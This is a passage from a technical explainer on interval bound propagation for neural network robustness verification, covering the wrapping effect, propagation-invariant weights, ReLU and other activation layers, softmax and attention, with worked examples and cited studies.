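| cos θ, -sin θ |
| sin θ, cos θ |

The absolute values in each row of the rotation matrix add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, so the box around the rotated square is wider than the original square by this factor. For 45 degrees the factor is √2. Eight such rotations return every point to where it started, but the box grows by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16. The program's final box is 1.6 wide, although the true set is still the original square of width 0.1.

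Dividing the full turn into smaller rotations makes the bounds looser. Quarter turns are an exception and cause no loss, because a square rotated by 90 degrees fits its box exactly.

| Rotations in a full turn | Angle of each | Growth per rotation | Growth over the full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.41 | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.31 | 72 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.18 | 178 |

As the angle shrinks, the total growth approaches e^(2π), about 535. Krukowski and colleagues mention the same difficulty in differential equation solvers, where shorter time steps increase overestimation.

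The enclosure can even grow without limit while the true set shrinks. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives the example of a digital filter, which computes each new value from the two before it and from three input signals u:

x_n = 1.8·x_(n-1) - 0.9·x_(n-2) + 0.047·(u_(n-2) + u_(n-1) + u_n)

With signals between 9.95 and 10.05, the values settle near 14, but interval arithmetic gives bounds with a width of 0.1 at the first step, 117 at the tenth and about 4 · 10^170 at the five-hundredth. The difference comes from the minus sign in front of 0.9, which keeps the values stable. Interval subtraction adds widths, so the widths follow the same equation with +0.9 instead of −0.9.

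The spectral radius of a matrix A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, determines whether repeated multiplication by A makes vectors shrink or grow in the long run. For the filter it is about 0.95, so differences between starting values shrink to zero. The interval widths depend instead on the spectral radius of |A|, which is about 2.2, so they more than double at each step. If a linear network applied this matrix in every layer, its interval bounds would get exponentially looser with depth.

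Revol compares several remedies. One is to compute A^k and box the set only at every k-th step. The powers of A shrink towards zero, so for some k the spectral radius of |A^k| is below 1, and the intervals then stop growing. Another, due to Rudolf Lohner, uses boxes whose sides turn with the set instead of staying parallel to the axes. For d variables, each step of Lohner's method takes on the order of d³ operations, compared with d² for multiplying a box by a matrix. Zhang tests the effect on the rotating square with an algorithm that uses many small boxes to cover the true set to within 0.02. When the algorithm boxed the set at every internal step, it needed more and more boxes as the square turned. With a method of Lohner's type, it needed 85 boxes at each of nine moments during the full turn.

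### Random layers

Krukowski and colleagues calculate how quickly the wrapping effect grows in a network whose layers are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect space without changing any length. They choose these matrices because developers can use them as the starting weights of a deep network.

Each row of an orthogonal matrix has length 1. If the row has n entries of similar size, each is about 1/√n in absolute value, and the n absolute values add up to roughly √n. For a random row the average sum is close to

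√(2n/π)

Each layer therefore multiplies the radius of the IBP box by about this factor. Several random orthogonal layers compose into one random orthogonal layer, so the radius of the true hull grows by the factor only once, however many layers there are.

For n = 100, the factor is about 8. Starting from a radius of 1, IBP gives a radius of more than 32,000 after five layers. The hull's radius is still about 8, so IBP overestimates it by a factor of about 4,000.

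As stated, the theorem covers any sequence of orthogonal matrices, but its proof requires random ones. The absolute values in a row of an n × n orthogonal matrix can sum to anything from 1 to √n. The sum is 1 for matrices that only reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, and these cause no excess at any depth. The 45-degree rotation in Moore's example reaches the maximum of √2 for n = 2, so it is the worst rotation in the plane. For random orthogonal matrices, the sum is about 80% of the maximum. Mao and colleagues find a loss that also grows with the square root of the width when the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution.

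They also analyse a pair of layers in which the first compresses d numbers to k and the second maps these back to d. If the data lie in the right k-dimensional subspace, the pair reproduces every data point exactly. For a random subspace and very large d, however, the radius of the hull grows on average by a factor of about √(2k/π), and that of the IBP box by about 2k/π. With k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. The hull grows because the input box also contains points outside the subspace, and their images spread over a larger box.

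### Weights that cause no excess

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if IBP returns the interval hull for every input box. For two linear layers, V after W, they give the exact condition. For every input j and output i, the path weights

V_i1·W_1j, V_i2·W_2j, V_i3·W_3j, ...

must contain no two numbers of opposite sign. The absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values exactly when no two terms have opposite signs, so the two formulas for the radius agree under this condition and only then. The running example fails it because of x2. The same condition on paths applies to deeper linear networks, but it becomes harder to meet because there are more paths. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, 10,000 paths connect every input to every output.

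Random weights almost never meet the condition. With ten hidden neurons and random signs, all ten paths from one input to one output have the same sign with probability 1 in 512, and the condition must hold for every input-output pair.

Networks without negative weights are always propagation invariant, but their outputs can never fall when an input rises, which excludes most useful functions. Mao and colleagues note that such networks perform much worse. Invariance does not require non-negative weights, but the alternatives are nearly as restrictive.

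Suppose no weight is zero, and choose two inputs and two outputs. They correspond to four entries of VW. Four paths run through each hidden neuron, one for each entry, and the weight of a path is the product of the two network weights along it. The product of the four path weights contains each of these network weights twice, so it is a square and therefore positive. In an invariant network, each entry of VW has the same sign as all of its paths, so the product of the four entries is also positive, and the signs of any three determine the sign of the fourth.

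If VW has d rows and d columns, the signs in its first row and first column determine all the others, so only 2d - 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely. For d = 100, this is 199 out of 10,000.

In such a network, if one input raises output A and lowers output B, then every input moves A and B in opposite directions, so no input can be evidence for both. The network is also equivalent to one with only positive weights, because reversing the signs of suitable inputs, hidden neurons and outputs makes every weight positive.

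Zero weights relax this restriction. If W is the identity matrix, each input reaches each output along only one path with a non-zero weight, so V can have any signs. The count of 2d - 1 therefore doesn't carry over directly to convolutional layers, whose matrices are mostly zeros. Mao and colleagues report that training with IBP bounds moves a network's weights towards invariance and lowers its ordinary accuracy.

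### Skip connections

Many deep networks have skip connections, which add the input x of a block of layers to the layers' output F(x). IBP encloses x and F(x) separately and adds the two radii, although F(x) depends on x. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in the sum of two expressions for which Krukowski and colleagues obtained [-5, 9] instead of [1, 3].

If F is a single linear layer with matrix M, the whole block has the matrix I + M, where I is the identity matrix. The radius of the hull is |I + M|r, while IBP gives (I + |M|)r. These differ only for neurons with a negative entry on the diagonal of M, where F subtracts a multiple of the neuron's own input. For example, a block that computes x - x/2 halves the radius, but IBP gives 1.5 times the original radius.

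The effect compounds over many blocks. Ten blocks that each compute x - x/10 shrink the true radius to 0.35 times its original value, while the IBP radius grows to 2.59 times the original, so the tightness is about 0.13. With only one variable, the true set is an interval and fits its box exactly, so all of this excess comes from the dependency problem. Programs that solve differential equations use steps of the same form, x + hΦ(x) with a small h, and Revol lists these among the calculations in which the wrapping effect occurs.

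But a skip connection can also keep the boxes small. If a block computes x + Mx and the absolute values in each row of M add up to at most 0.1, the block multiplies the largest radius by at most 1.1, while a random orthogonal layer of 100 neurons multiplies it by about 8.

When F is linear, a program can avoid the excess by computing I + M before computing any bounds. This no longer works when F contains a ReLU. For x in [-1, 1], the block x - ReLU(x) leaves negative numbers unchanged and maps the others to zero, so its true range is [-1, 0], but IBP returns [-2, 1].

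Networks with skip connections can be trained with IBP. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet, an image classifier with skip connections, on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. IBP alone failed to prove correct and robust classification at ε = 1/255 for 93.87% of the test images. Under attack, the network misclassified 90.88%, so a perfect verifier could have proved robustness for at most about another 3% of the images. But the network misclassified 84% of the images even without an attack, compared with 49% after ordinary training.

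### Merging linear maps before bounding them

The theorem on linear networks suggests multiplying adjacent linear maps together before computing a box. The merged map has no intermediate box, so the bounds don't loosen between its parts. This is always possible at the end of a classifier, where the subtraction of class scores directly follows the last linear layer.

Let z be the output of the last hidden layer, with a box of radius r, and let W and b now belong to the layer that computes the scores. The score of a wrong class i minus the score of the true class t is

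(W_i - W_t)·z + b_i - b_t

where W_i and W_t are the rows of W for the two classes. Gowal and colleagues bound this expression directly. Its radius is the sum of |W_ik - W_tk|·r_k over the hidden neurons k. If a program bounds the two scores first and then subtracts, it gets the sum of (|W_ik| + |W_tk|)·r_k instead. A hidden neuron adds to the excess exactly when both scores give it weights of the same sign, since the subtraction would then cancel part of its effect.

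For example, let two hidden neurons z1 and z2 each range over [0, 2]. The true class has the score 2·z1 + z2 + 1 and a wrong class has the score 2·z1 - z2. The wrong score minus the true score is -2·z2 - 1, which lies in [-5, -1], so the wrong class never wins. Bounding each score separately gives [1, 7] for the true class and [-2, 4] for the wrong one. Subtracting these intervals gives [-9, 3], which includes positive values and so can't rule out the wrong class winning.

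The merger takes very little computation, because it only subtracts one row of weights from another. In general, merging two n × n layers means multiplying their matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications, while passing a box through one of them takes about n². During training, a program would have to repeat the matrix product after every change to the weights.

*Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019), the conference version of Gowal and colleagues' work, lists the merger among the improvements over an earlier method of training with intervals. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with and without it and found a "small but consistent improvement", mainly in networks with limited capacity. A small gain is plausible because the merger removes the excess from only one layer and training with IBP already reduces the excess elsewhere.

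Earlier in the network, ReLUs separate the linear layers and generally prevent them from being merged. But a ReLU is linear on the input box if its input keeps the same sign over the whole box, because it then either passes its input on unchanged or returns zero. If every ReLU is linear on the box, the theorem on linear networks applies to the whole network, with the weights of the neurons that return zero removed.

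The running example becomes such a network if x1 ranges over [2, 4] and x2 still ranges over [-1, 1]. Both a1 and a2 then lie in [1, 5], so neither ReLU changes anything, and the output is 2·x1, whose true range is [4, 8]. IBP adds [1, 5] and [1, 5] to get [2, 10]. The tightness is 1/2, as on the original box, but here all the excess comes from the linear layers.

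## ReLU layers: why exact single steps give a loose network

On the running example's original box, with both inputs in [-1, 1], each ReLU sets some of the values it receives to zero. Although this step is nonlinear, a ReLU layer handles boxes more precisely than a linear layer does.

### A ReLU layer maps a box onto a box

A single ReLU maps an interval [l, u] exactly onto [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A whole layer of ReLUs likewise maps a box exactly onto a box. Each value in a neuron's output interval comes from some input in that neuron's input interval, and because the coordinates of a box vary independently, some point of the input box produces any given combination of these outputs. Unlike a linear layer, a ReLU layer that receives a box therefore adds no impossible points.

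ReLU also never widens an interval or increases its excess width, because its outputs for two inputs are never further apart than the inputs. Suppose a neuron's true input range is [-1, 3], but the program computed [-5, 3]. ReLU maps both intervals onto [0, 3], so the excess disappears.

The ReLU removes only excess below zero. If the true range is [-1, 0] and the computed one is [-1, 1], the true output is always 0, while the computed output is [0, 1]. The excess width is 1 both before and after the ReLU, but the tightness falls from 1/2 to 0 because the true range has shrunk to a point.

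### Active, inactive and unstable neurons

The rule has three cases, depending on the signs of the two ends.

| State of the ReLU | Input interval [l, u] | Output interval | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | l is zero or more | [l, u] | [1, 3] becomes [1, 3] |
| Always inactive | u is zero or less | [0, 0] | [-3, -1] becomes [0, 0] |
| Unstable | l is negative, u is positive | [0, u] | [-1, 3] becomes [0, 3] |

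In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) bound the errors of a network that decodes images sent by radio. They call a ReLU stable if it is always active or always inactive, which makes it linear on its input interval. An unstable ReLU is nonlinear because it sets the negative part of the interval to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This halves the interval's width if the interval is centred on zero.

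The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the size of the input box. In *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks*, Csendes (2024) used a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and counted the images of handwritten digits for which at least one ReLU received an interval containing zero. He found 9,178 such images with input intervals of width 0.1; 2,389 with width 0.01; 310 with width 0.001; 32 with width 0.0001; and none with width 10^-8. For narrow intervals, the count falls almost in proportion to the width, as expected, because a ReLU is unstable only if its input at the centre of the box is closer to zero than the radius of its interval.

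Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the networks and perturbation sizes that researchers usually study. In a network with thousands of neurons, that still leaves dozens of ReLUs that a program can't replace with a linear function.

### Where the excess arises

Mirman and colleagues build every ReLU network from a few elementary operations: copying a number, multiplying it by a constant, adding two numbers and applying ReLU. They also use constants, and they run operations in sequence or side by side. For every elementary operation except copying, the image of a box is another box, which interval arithmetic computes exactly. Copying maps an interval to the diagonal line segment of pairs (x, x), which interval arithmetic replaces with a square.

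Excess can therefore begin only where a network uses the same number more than once. Nearly every neuron sends its output to many neurons in the next layer, so this happens throughout an ordinary network. The extra points in the square can loosen later bounds only when a later neuron combines quantities that depend on different copies.

Csendes gives a very small example. Two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output subtracts one from the other:

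f(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(x)

The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] - [0, 1] = [-1, 1]. Both ReLUs are always active here and leave their inputs unchanged, so this is the dependency problem of x - x. Csendes also remarks that networks with a single hidden layer avoid the dependency problem. This is true of the hidden neurons, because each receives every input once, but his own example shows that it is not true of an output that combines them.

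This excess can also make a later ReLU look unstable when it is not. If the network adds 0.5 to f(x) and applies another ReLU, the true input of that ReLU is always 0.5. But the computed interval is [-0.5, 1.5], so the program has to treat the neuron as unstable.

Although ReLU adds no excess of its own, ReLU networks are harder to bound than linear ones because the ReLUs keep a program from merging the matrices. With a ReLU layer between matrices W and V, the network computes V · ReLU(W · x). If some of the ReLUs are unstable, no single matrix gives the same result on the whole box. A program that stores only intervals must then form a box at every hidden layer, and each new box can add to the wrapping effect.

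IBP loses the relation between a ReLU's input z and its output, which we can see by plotting one against the other for a single neuron. If z ranges over [-1, 3], the possible pairs lie on a bent line from (-1, 0) through (0, 0) to (3, 3). The two intervals that IBP keeps, [-1, 3] and [0, 3], allow every pair in a rectangle of area 12. The rectangle includes (-1, 3), a negative input with a large output, and (3, 0), a large input with an output of zero. Le and colleagues draw the same rectangle and attribute the growth of IBP bounds in deep networks to the loss of such relations.

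IBP also loses the relation between input and output when a ReLU is always active. If z ranges over [1, 3], the true pairs lie on the diagonal from (1, 1) to (3, 3), but the intervals allow the whole square. A program that keeps linear equations can recover the lost relation, because the single equation output = z describes the diagonal exactly. No single linear equation describes the bent line of an unstable ReLU. IBP loses nothing when a ReLU is always inactive, because the output is 0 for every input and the rectangle is a flat line.

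Unstable ReLUs narrow the boxes in a deep network, which slows their growth but doesn't stop it. For example, each of the random orthogonal layers of 100 neurons multiplies the radius of a box by about 8. Suppose a ReLU follows every layer but the last, all inputs range over [-1, 1], and the layers add no constants. Nearly all the intervals that reach the ReLUs are then roughly centred on zero, so each ReLU layer about halves the radius. After five linear layers, the radius is about 2,000, compared with 32,000 without ReLUs.

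The true outputs stay within [-10, 10] at any depth, because the longest input vectors in the box have length 10 (the square root of 100), an orthogonal matrix preserves length, and ReLU never increases it. The IBP interval after five layers is therefore at least 200 times too wide, even though every ReLU step was exact.

### The running example in full

The running example's first layer turns the input square into a diamond of pairs (a1, a2) with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). We find the true image of the hidden layer by applying ReLU to this diamond instead of to the box around it.

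Where a1 and a2 are both positive, ReLU changes nothing, so that quarter of the diamond remains a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Where a1 is positive and a2 is negative, ReLU sets a2 to zero, so the quarter collapses onto the triangle's lower edge. The quarter where a1 is negative and a2 is positive collapses onto the left edge, and the quarter where both are negative collapses to the point (0, 0). The image of the hidden layer is therefore the triangle, which has area 2.

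IBP starts from the box around the diamond, where both intervals are [-2, 2], and gets [0, 2] for each ReLU output. These intervals form a square of area 4, and the triangle fills half of it, just as the diamond filled half of its box. The other half consists of pairs whose sum is greater than 2. The most extreme is the corner (2, 2), which would require x1 = 2, outside the input box.

The output y is the sum of the two numbers. On the triangle, the sum runs from 0 to 2, which is the true range. On the square, it runs from 0 to 4, twice as wide, because the square includes the impossible corner, the only point where the sum reaches 4.

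Calculating the hidden layer more carefully wouldn't help as long as the program stores the result as a box. Both hidden intervals are already exact, because the first output reaches 2 at the input (1, 1) and the second reaches 2 at (1, -1). The square with both coordinates in [0, 2] is therefore the interval hull of the triangle. The excess comes from storing the outputs as two separate intervals, which loses the constraint that they never add up to more than 2.

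### Fixed activation patterns

The activation pattern of a network at a given input lists which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix D with ones on the diagonal for active neurons and zeros everywhere else. A network with two hidden layers then computes

f(x) = W3 · D2 · (W2 · D1 · (W1 · x + b1) + b2) + b3

This is an affine map, so if the pattern stays the same throughout the input box, a program can merge the layers and get exact ranges, as it can for a linear network.

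The steering network of Wang and colleagues is of this kind. Its inputs are the distance x of an approaching aircraft, in [4, 6], and the angle y of its approach, in [1, 5]. The two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y, which lies in [11, 27], and x + y, which lies in [5, 11]. Both intervals are positive, so both ReLUs are always active. The output is the first neuron minus the second, and interval arithmetic gives [11 - 11, 27 - 5] = [0, 22]. The value 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second. If the program merges the layers first, the output becomes x + 2y, and the exact range is [6, 16].

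If some ReLUs are unstable, the input box splits into regions with different patterns, and the network is affine on each. In the running example, a1 is zero on one diagonal of the input square and a2 is zero on the other, so the regions are the four triangles between the diagonals.

| Part of the input square | Active ReLUs | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right triangle | Both | 2·x1 | [0, 2] |
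| Top triangle | Only a1 | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] |
| Bottom triangle | Only a2 | x1 - x2 | [0, 2] |
| Left triangle | Neither | 0 | [0, 0] |

An affine function on a triangle takes its extreme values at the corners, so three evaluations per triangle are enough. The union of the four ranges is [0, 2], the exact range of y. The centre-radius rule is no longer enough because the regions are not boxes. Applied to the whole square, it gives [-2, 2] for 2·x1, but the negative values occur only in the left half, where this formula doesn't apply. In larger networks the regions have many flat faces, and linear programming, a standard and fairly fast method, can find the extreme values on each region.

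The difficulty is the number of regions. Each unstable ReLU can be active or inactive, so k unstable ReLUs allow up to 2^k patterns, which is 4 for two ReLUs, about a million for 20 and about 10^30 for 100. Some patterns may not occur. For example, with two inputs, 20 neurons in the first hidden layer switch along 20 lines, which cut the plane into at most 211 pieces. But all 2^k patterns can occur when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, and an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs. Gowal and colleagues' largest model for small colour images has 230,000 hidden units. If 1% of them were unstable, there could be up to 2^2300 patterns, a number with nearly 700 digits. Better algorithms can skip many patterns, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard.

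The problem disappears on very small boxes. If no ReLU input is zero at a given point, the activation pattern stays the same throughout a small enough box around that point. The formulas for linear networks then give both the hull's radius and the IBP radius, once the weights of the inactive neurons are removed. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of these two radii the local tightness.

They compared local tightness with the true tightness, which they computed with an exact solver, for a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. The average relative error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. So in that network, a linear calculation at the centre of the box gives nearly the true tightness, and the ReLUs that switch inside the box change it very little. The result could differ for larger boxes and for networks with more unstable neurons.

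ReLUs can make IBP relatively more precise. For a network with one hidden layer and random weights, Mao and colleagues calculate that adding ReLUs raises the tightness by a factor that approaches √2 as the layer gets wider. With 500 hidden neurons, the tightness is about 0.056 without ReLUs and so about 0.08 with them. Halving the width of a linear network would raise its tightness by the same factor, and at a typical input about half of the randomly weighted neurons are inactive.

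### Two published examples

A small network published by Mao and colleagues shows how the loss of relations makes a proof fail. It has one hidden ReLU layer and assigns two class scores to points in the square where both inputs lie in [-1, 1]. Class 1 is correct, and the largest true value of y2 - y1 is -0.3, so the network is robust. But even the smallest box around the outputs of the hidden layer contains points that the layer never produces. IBP includes those points when it bounds the last linear layer, and its upper bound on y2 - y1 is 0.6, which is too high to prove robustness.

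The running example can reproduce both numbers. Suppose its output y determines the score difference as follows:

y2 - y1 = 0.45·y - 1.2

For y in the true range [0, 2], the difference lies in [-1.2, -0.3], so class 1 always wins. For y in the IBP range [0, 4], the difference lies in [-1.2, 0.6], so IBP cannot prove that class 1 wins. The value 0.6 comes from the corner (2, 2) of the hidden box, a pair of values that the two hidden neurons cannot take at the same time.

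The network by Mirman and colleagues has one input, three hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. It should give a negative output near -2, a positive one near 0 and a negative one near 2:

a1 = ReLU(x), a2 = ReLU(-x)
b1 = ReLU(2 - a1 - a2), b2 = ReLU(a1 + a2 - 2)
c1 = ReLU(b1), c2 = ReLU(1 - b2)
f = c1 - c2

The sum a1 + a2 is the absolute value of x. The output is 1 at 0, -1 at both -2 and 2, and 0 at -3, -1, 1 and 3. The network therefore gives the correct sign at every point less than 1 away from -2, 0 or 2. The table compares the IBP intervals with the true ranges on two input intervals. The third interval, [-3, -1], gives the same results as [1, 3] with a1 and a2 exchanged.

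| Quantity | IBP, x in [1, 3] | True, x in [1, 3] | IBP, x in [-1, 1] | True, x in [-1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| a2 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| a1 + a2 | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| b1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [1, 2] |
| b2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| c1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [1, 2] |
| c2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
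| f | [-1, 1] | [-1, 0] | [-1, 1] | [0, 1] |

IBP returns [-1, 1] in every case, but the excess arises at different steps. For x in [1, 3], every interval is exact until the final subtraction. An output of 1 would need c1 = 1 and c2 = 0 at once, but c1 is 1 only at x = 1 and c2 is 0 only at x = 3. For x in [-1, 1], the excess appears when the network adds a1 and a2. At most one of them is positive at any input, but IBP allows both to be 1, so its upper bound on their sum is 2. After that step all the ReLUs are stable, and the excess passes through them unchanged.

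The true output is exactly 0 at the ends of these input intervals, so we also consider smaller intervals. Around 0 with radius r, where r is at most 1, the true range is [1 - r, 1] and IBP gives [1 - 2r, 1]. Around 2, the true range is [-1, r - 1] and IBP gives [-1, 2r - 1]. The network's output has the correct sign for every radius below 1, but IBP can prove this only for radii below 1/2.

Changing the weights of the later layers can extend this radius only a little. The inputs to the second ReLU layer are 2 - a1 - a2 and a1 + a2 - 2. For radii of 2/3 or more, the IBP box for these two numbers around x = 0 overlaps the one around x = 2. Whatever their weights, the later layers map any point in the overlap to an output in both final intervals, so IBP can't prove one interval positive and the other negative. The true sets of pairs don't overlap for any radius below 1. A different first layer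 might keep the boxes separate at larger radii, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* that for some simple datasets no choice of network removes the gap entirely.

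## Other nonlinear layers: sigmoid, GELU, softmax, attention and normalisation

Any layer that applies a continuous function to each number separately, such as ReLU, maps a box exactly onto a box. A program can bound such a layer exactly if it is given the points where the function changes direction. Softmax, attention and normalisation combine several numbers in every output. The exact range of a single softmax output is easy to compute, but attention and normalisation use the same inputs in several places, so the usual interval rules for them can be very loose.

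### Sigmoid, tanh and pooling

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)), rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from -1 to 1. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes, we can bound both as we do ReLU, by applying the function to the two ends of the interval. On [-2, 2] this gives the exact ranges, [0.119, 0.881] for the sigmoid and [-0.964, 0.964] for tanh.

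Tanh and the sigmoid do not increase the excess width that arrives from earlier layers. The slope of tanh is at most 1, and the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so the sigmoid reduces the excess width at least fourfold.

The rule requires the program to treat tanh as a single operation. The textbook formula, (e^x - e^(-x)) / (e^x + e^(-x)), contains x four times. On [-2, 2], the natural interval extension of this formula divides [-7.25, 7.25] by [0.27, 14.78] and returns [-26.8, 26.8]. The equivalent formula 1 - 2/(e^(2x) + 1) contains x only once and gives the exact range.

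Max pooling, common in image classifiers, replaces each small patch of numbers with the largest. The maximum is monotone too, so the ends of the input intervals are again enough to compute its bounds. Average pooling is a linear map. *SHIELD* (2025), on training networks with intervals, computes both kinds of pooling separately on the lower and upper ends. This gives exact bounds for each output, so any difference in width comes from the functions' true ranges. *SHIELD* recommends average pooling because its bounds are often tighter, but either kind can give the narrower interval. For the intervals [0, 1] and [5, 5], the maximum is always 5, while the average ranges over [2.5, 3]. If the patches overlap, neighbouring outputs share inputs, and the output box contains impossible combinations, as it does after a linear layer.

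### GELU and SiLU

Many recent networks replace ReLU with a smooth function of similar shape. The two most common are

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x) and SiLU(x) = x · σ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that both functions have their minimum at a negative input and approach zero from below as the input falls further. They are therefore not monotone, and the two ends of an interval are not enough.

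Evaluating GELU only at the ends of [-2, 0] gives the interval [-0.046, 0], which is unsound because GELU(-1) is about -0.159. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the minimum as about -0.17, near x = -0.75. If the input interval contains this point, the exact lower bound is the minimum and the exact upper bound is the larger of the two end values. Otherwise GELU is monotone on the interval, and the end values are the exact bounds. The natural interval extension of x · Φ(x) is sound without locating the minimum, but on [-2, 0] it returns [-1, 0], about six times as wide as the true range.

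The bound also has to match the version of GELU that the network uses. The exact function has a minimum of about -0.16997, but many networks use a tanh approximation, whose minimum is about -0.17004. A lower bound of -0.17 is therefore sound for the exact function but not for the approximation.

GELU can slightly increase excess width. Its slope ranges from -0.128 to 1.128 (*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, 2026), so it can widen an interval by up to about 13%.

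### Polynomial enclosures of activation functions

*Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning*, a University of Texas at El Paso report by Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues, describes the evaluation of activation functions as "one of the primary sources of interval overestimation". To reduce it, the researchers approximate the activation function by a polynomial of degree 5, evaluate the polynomial in interval arithmetic, and widen the result by a certified bound on the approximation error. In a second version, they split the input interval into three pieces, fit a polynomial to each, and take the smallest interval that contains all three results. They tested both versions on [-2, 2].

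| Function | One polynomial | Three polynomials | Exact range, from the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | [-4.306, 4.306] | [-1.378, 1.378] | [-0.964, 0.964] |
| Sigmoid | [-0.189, 1.189] | [0.066, 0.934] | [0.119, 0.881] |

Splitting the interval raises the tightness for tanh from 0.22 to 0.70, but evaluating tanh at the interval's two endpoints gives a tightness of 1. Reyna-Cruz and colleagues compare their enclosures with each other and with the true range, but not with this simpler method.

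Most of the width arises because x appears three times in the polynomial that approximates tanh, which has the form ax - bx³ + cx⁵ with positive a, b and c. At x = 2 the middle term cancels much of the other two, but interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and then adds the bounds. The best polynomial is never more than 0.964 away from tanh, since even the constant 0 is that close, so the approximation error can't explain an upper end of 4.306.

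Sigmoid and tanh layers add no excess width to interval bounds if the program evaluates the functions at the endpoints of each input interval. As with ReLU, the excess arises in the linear layers, which the program can't merge because the activation functions lie between them. The report's claim applies much better to methods that keep track of linear relations between neurons. These methods bound linear layers without loss, so all their excess comes from nonlinear operations.

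A polynomial could be useful if the program kept it as a function of x instead of reducing it to an interval. On [-0.5, 0.5], for example, tanh(x) equals x + e, where the error e is at most 0.038 in either direction. Then x - tanh(x) equals -e and lies in [-0.038, 0.038], which is the exact range, while interval subtraction gives [-0.962, 0.962]. Affine arithmetic, which Krukowski and colleagues adapt to networks, works this way, replacing each nonlinear function with a linear approximation plus an error term. Polynomials can also help on systems that offer only addition and multiplication, such as some forms of computation on encrypted data. Reyna-Cruz and colleagues report that their approach works less well for ReLU, because a polynomial fits poorly around a kink.

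### Softmax

Softmax turns K scores into K positive weights that add up to 1:

p_j = e^(x_j) / (e^(x_1) + ... + e^(x_K))

Classifiers use softmax to turn class scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a proof of robustness doesn't need to include this last step. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also use softmax in the middle of the network, where a program has to account for it.

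Take two scores, each in [-1, 1]. The exponentials lie in [0.37, 2.72] and their sum in [0.74, 5.44], so the natural interval extension gives about [0.07, 3.69] for each weight, although no weight can exceed 1. This is the dependency problem, because the numerator also occurs in the denominator. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, start from an equivalent formula, which for two scores is

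p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(x_2 - x_1))

Each score occurs once here, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0.12, 0.88]. With more scores, p_1 rises with x_1 and falls with the others, so evaluating p_1 at two opposite corners of the score box gives its exact range.

These bounds do not get looser as the number of scores grows. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that if no score interval is wider than Δ, the widths of all the weight intervals add up to at most 2·sinh(Δ), which is about 0.2 for Δ = 0.1.

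Even when the interval for each weight is exact, the box contains combinations of weights that don't add up to 1. In the example with two scores, the true pairs lie on a line segment from (0.12, 0.88) to (0.88, 0.12), but the box also contains (0.88, 0.88). Suppose the next step uses the weights to average 10 and 11. The average equals 10 + p_2, so it ranges over [10.12, 10.88]. Interval arithmetic multiplies each number by its weight interval, adds the results, and gets [2.5, 18.5].

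A program can avoid this loss by bounding the weighted average directly. Raising one score moves the average towards the number that score weights. At the maximum, therefore, the scores of numbers above the average are at their upper ends and the scores of numbers below it are at their lower ends. Once the K numbers are sorted, only K + 1 of the 2^K corners of the score box need to be checked for the maximum. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves this and turns it into an algorithm. For the numbers 0, 1 and 3, with all three scores in [-1, 1], the algorithm gives the exact range, [0.43, 2.47]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.25, 3.15], whose upper end is above the largest of the three numbers.

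Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the algorithm inside a verifier that otherwise uses linear bounds. On small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with ε = 0.03, the algorithm raised the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8%. For networks that classify all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

They also prove that no sound method can give tighter bounds using only the scores' intervals. Tighter bounds require using relations between the scores, or between the scores and the numbers they weight, and attention creates both kinds of relation.

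### Attention

A transformer represents each piece of a text or image as a list of numbers, called a token. An attention head computes three lists from the tokens with affine maps: a query q from the token it is updating, and a key k_j and a value v_j from every token j it reads. It then computes

s_j = q · k_j / √m
output = p_1·v_1 + ... + p_K·v_K

where m is the length of the keys and the weights p_j are the softmax of the scores s_j. Tokens thus affect the output through several routes, and interval arithmetic treats these routes as independent.

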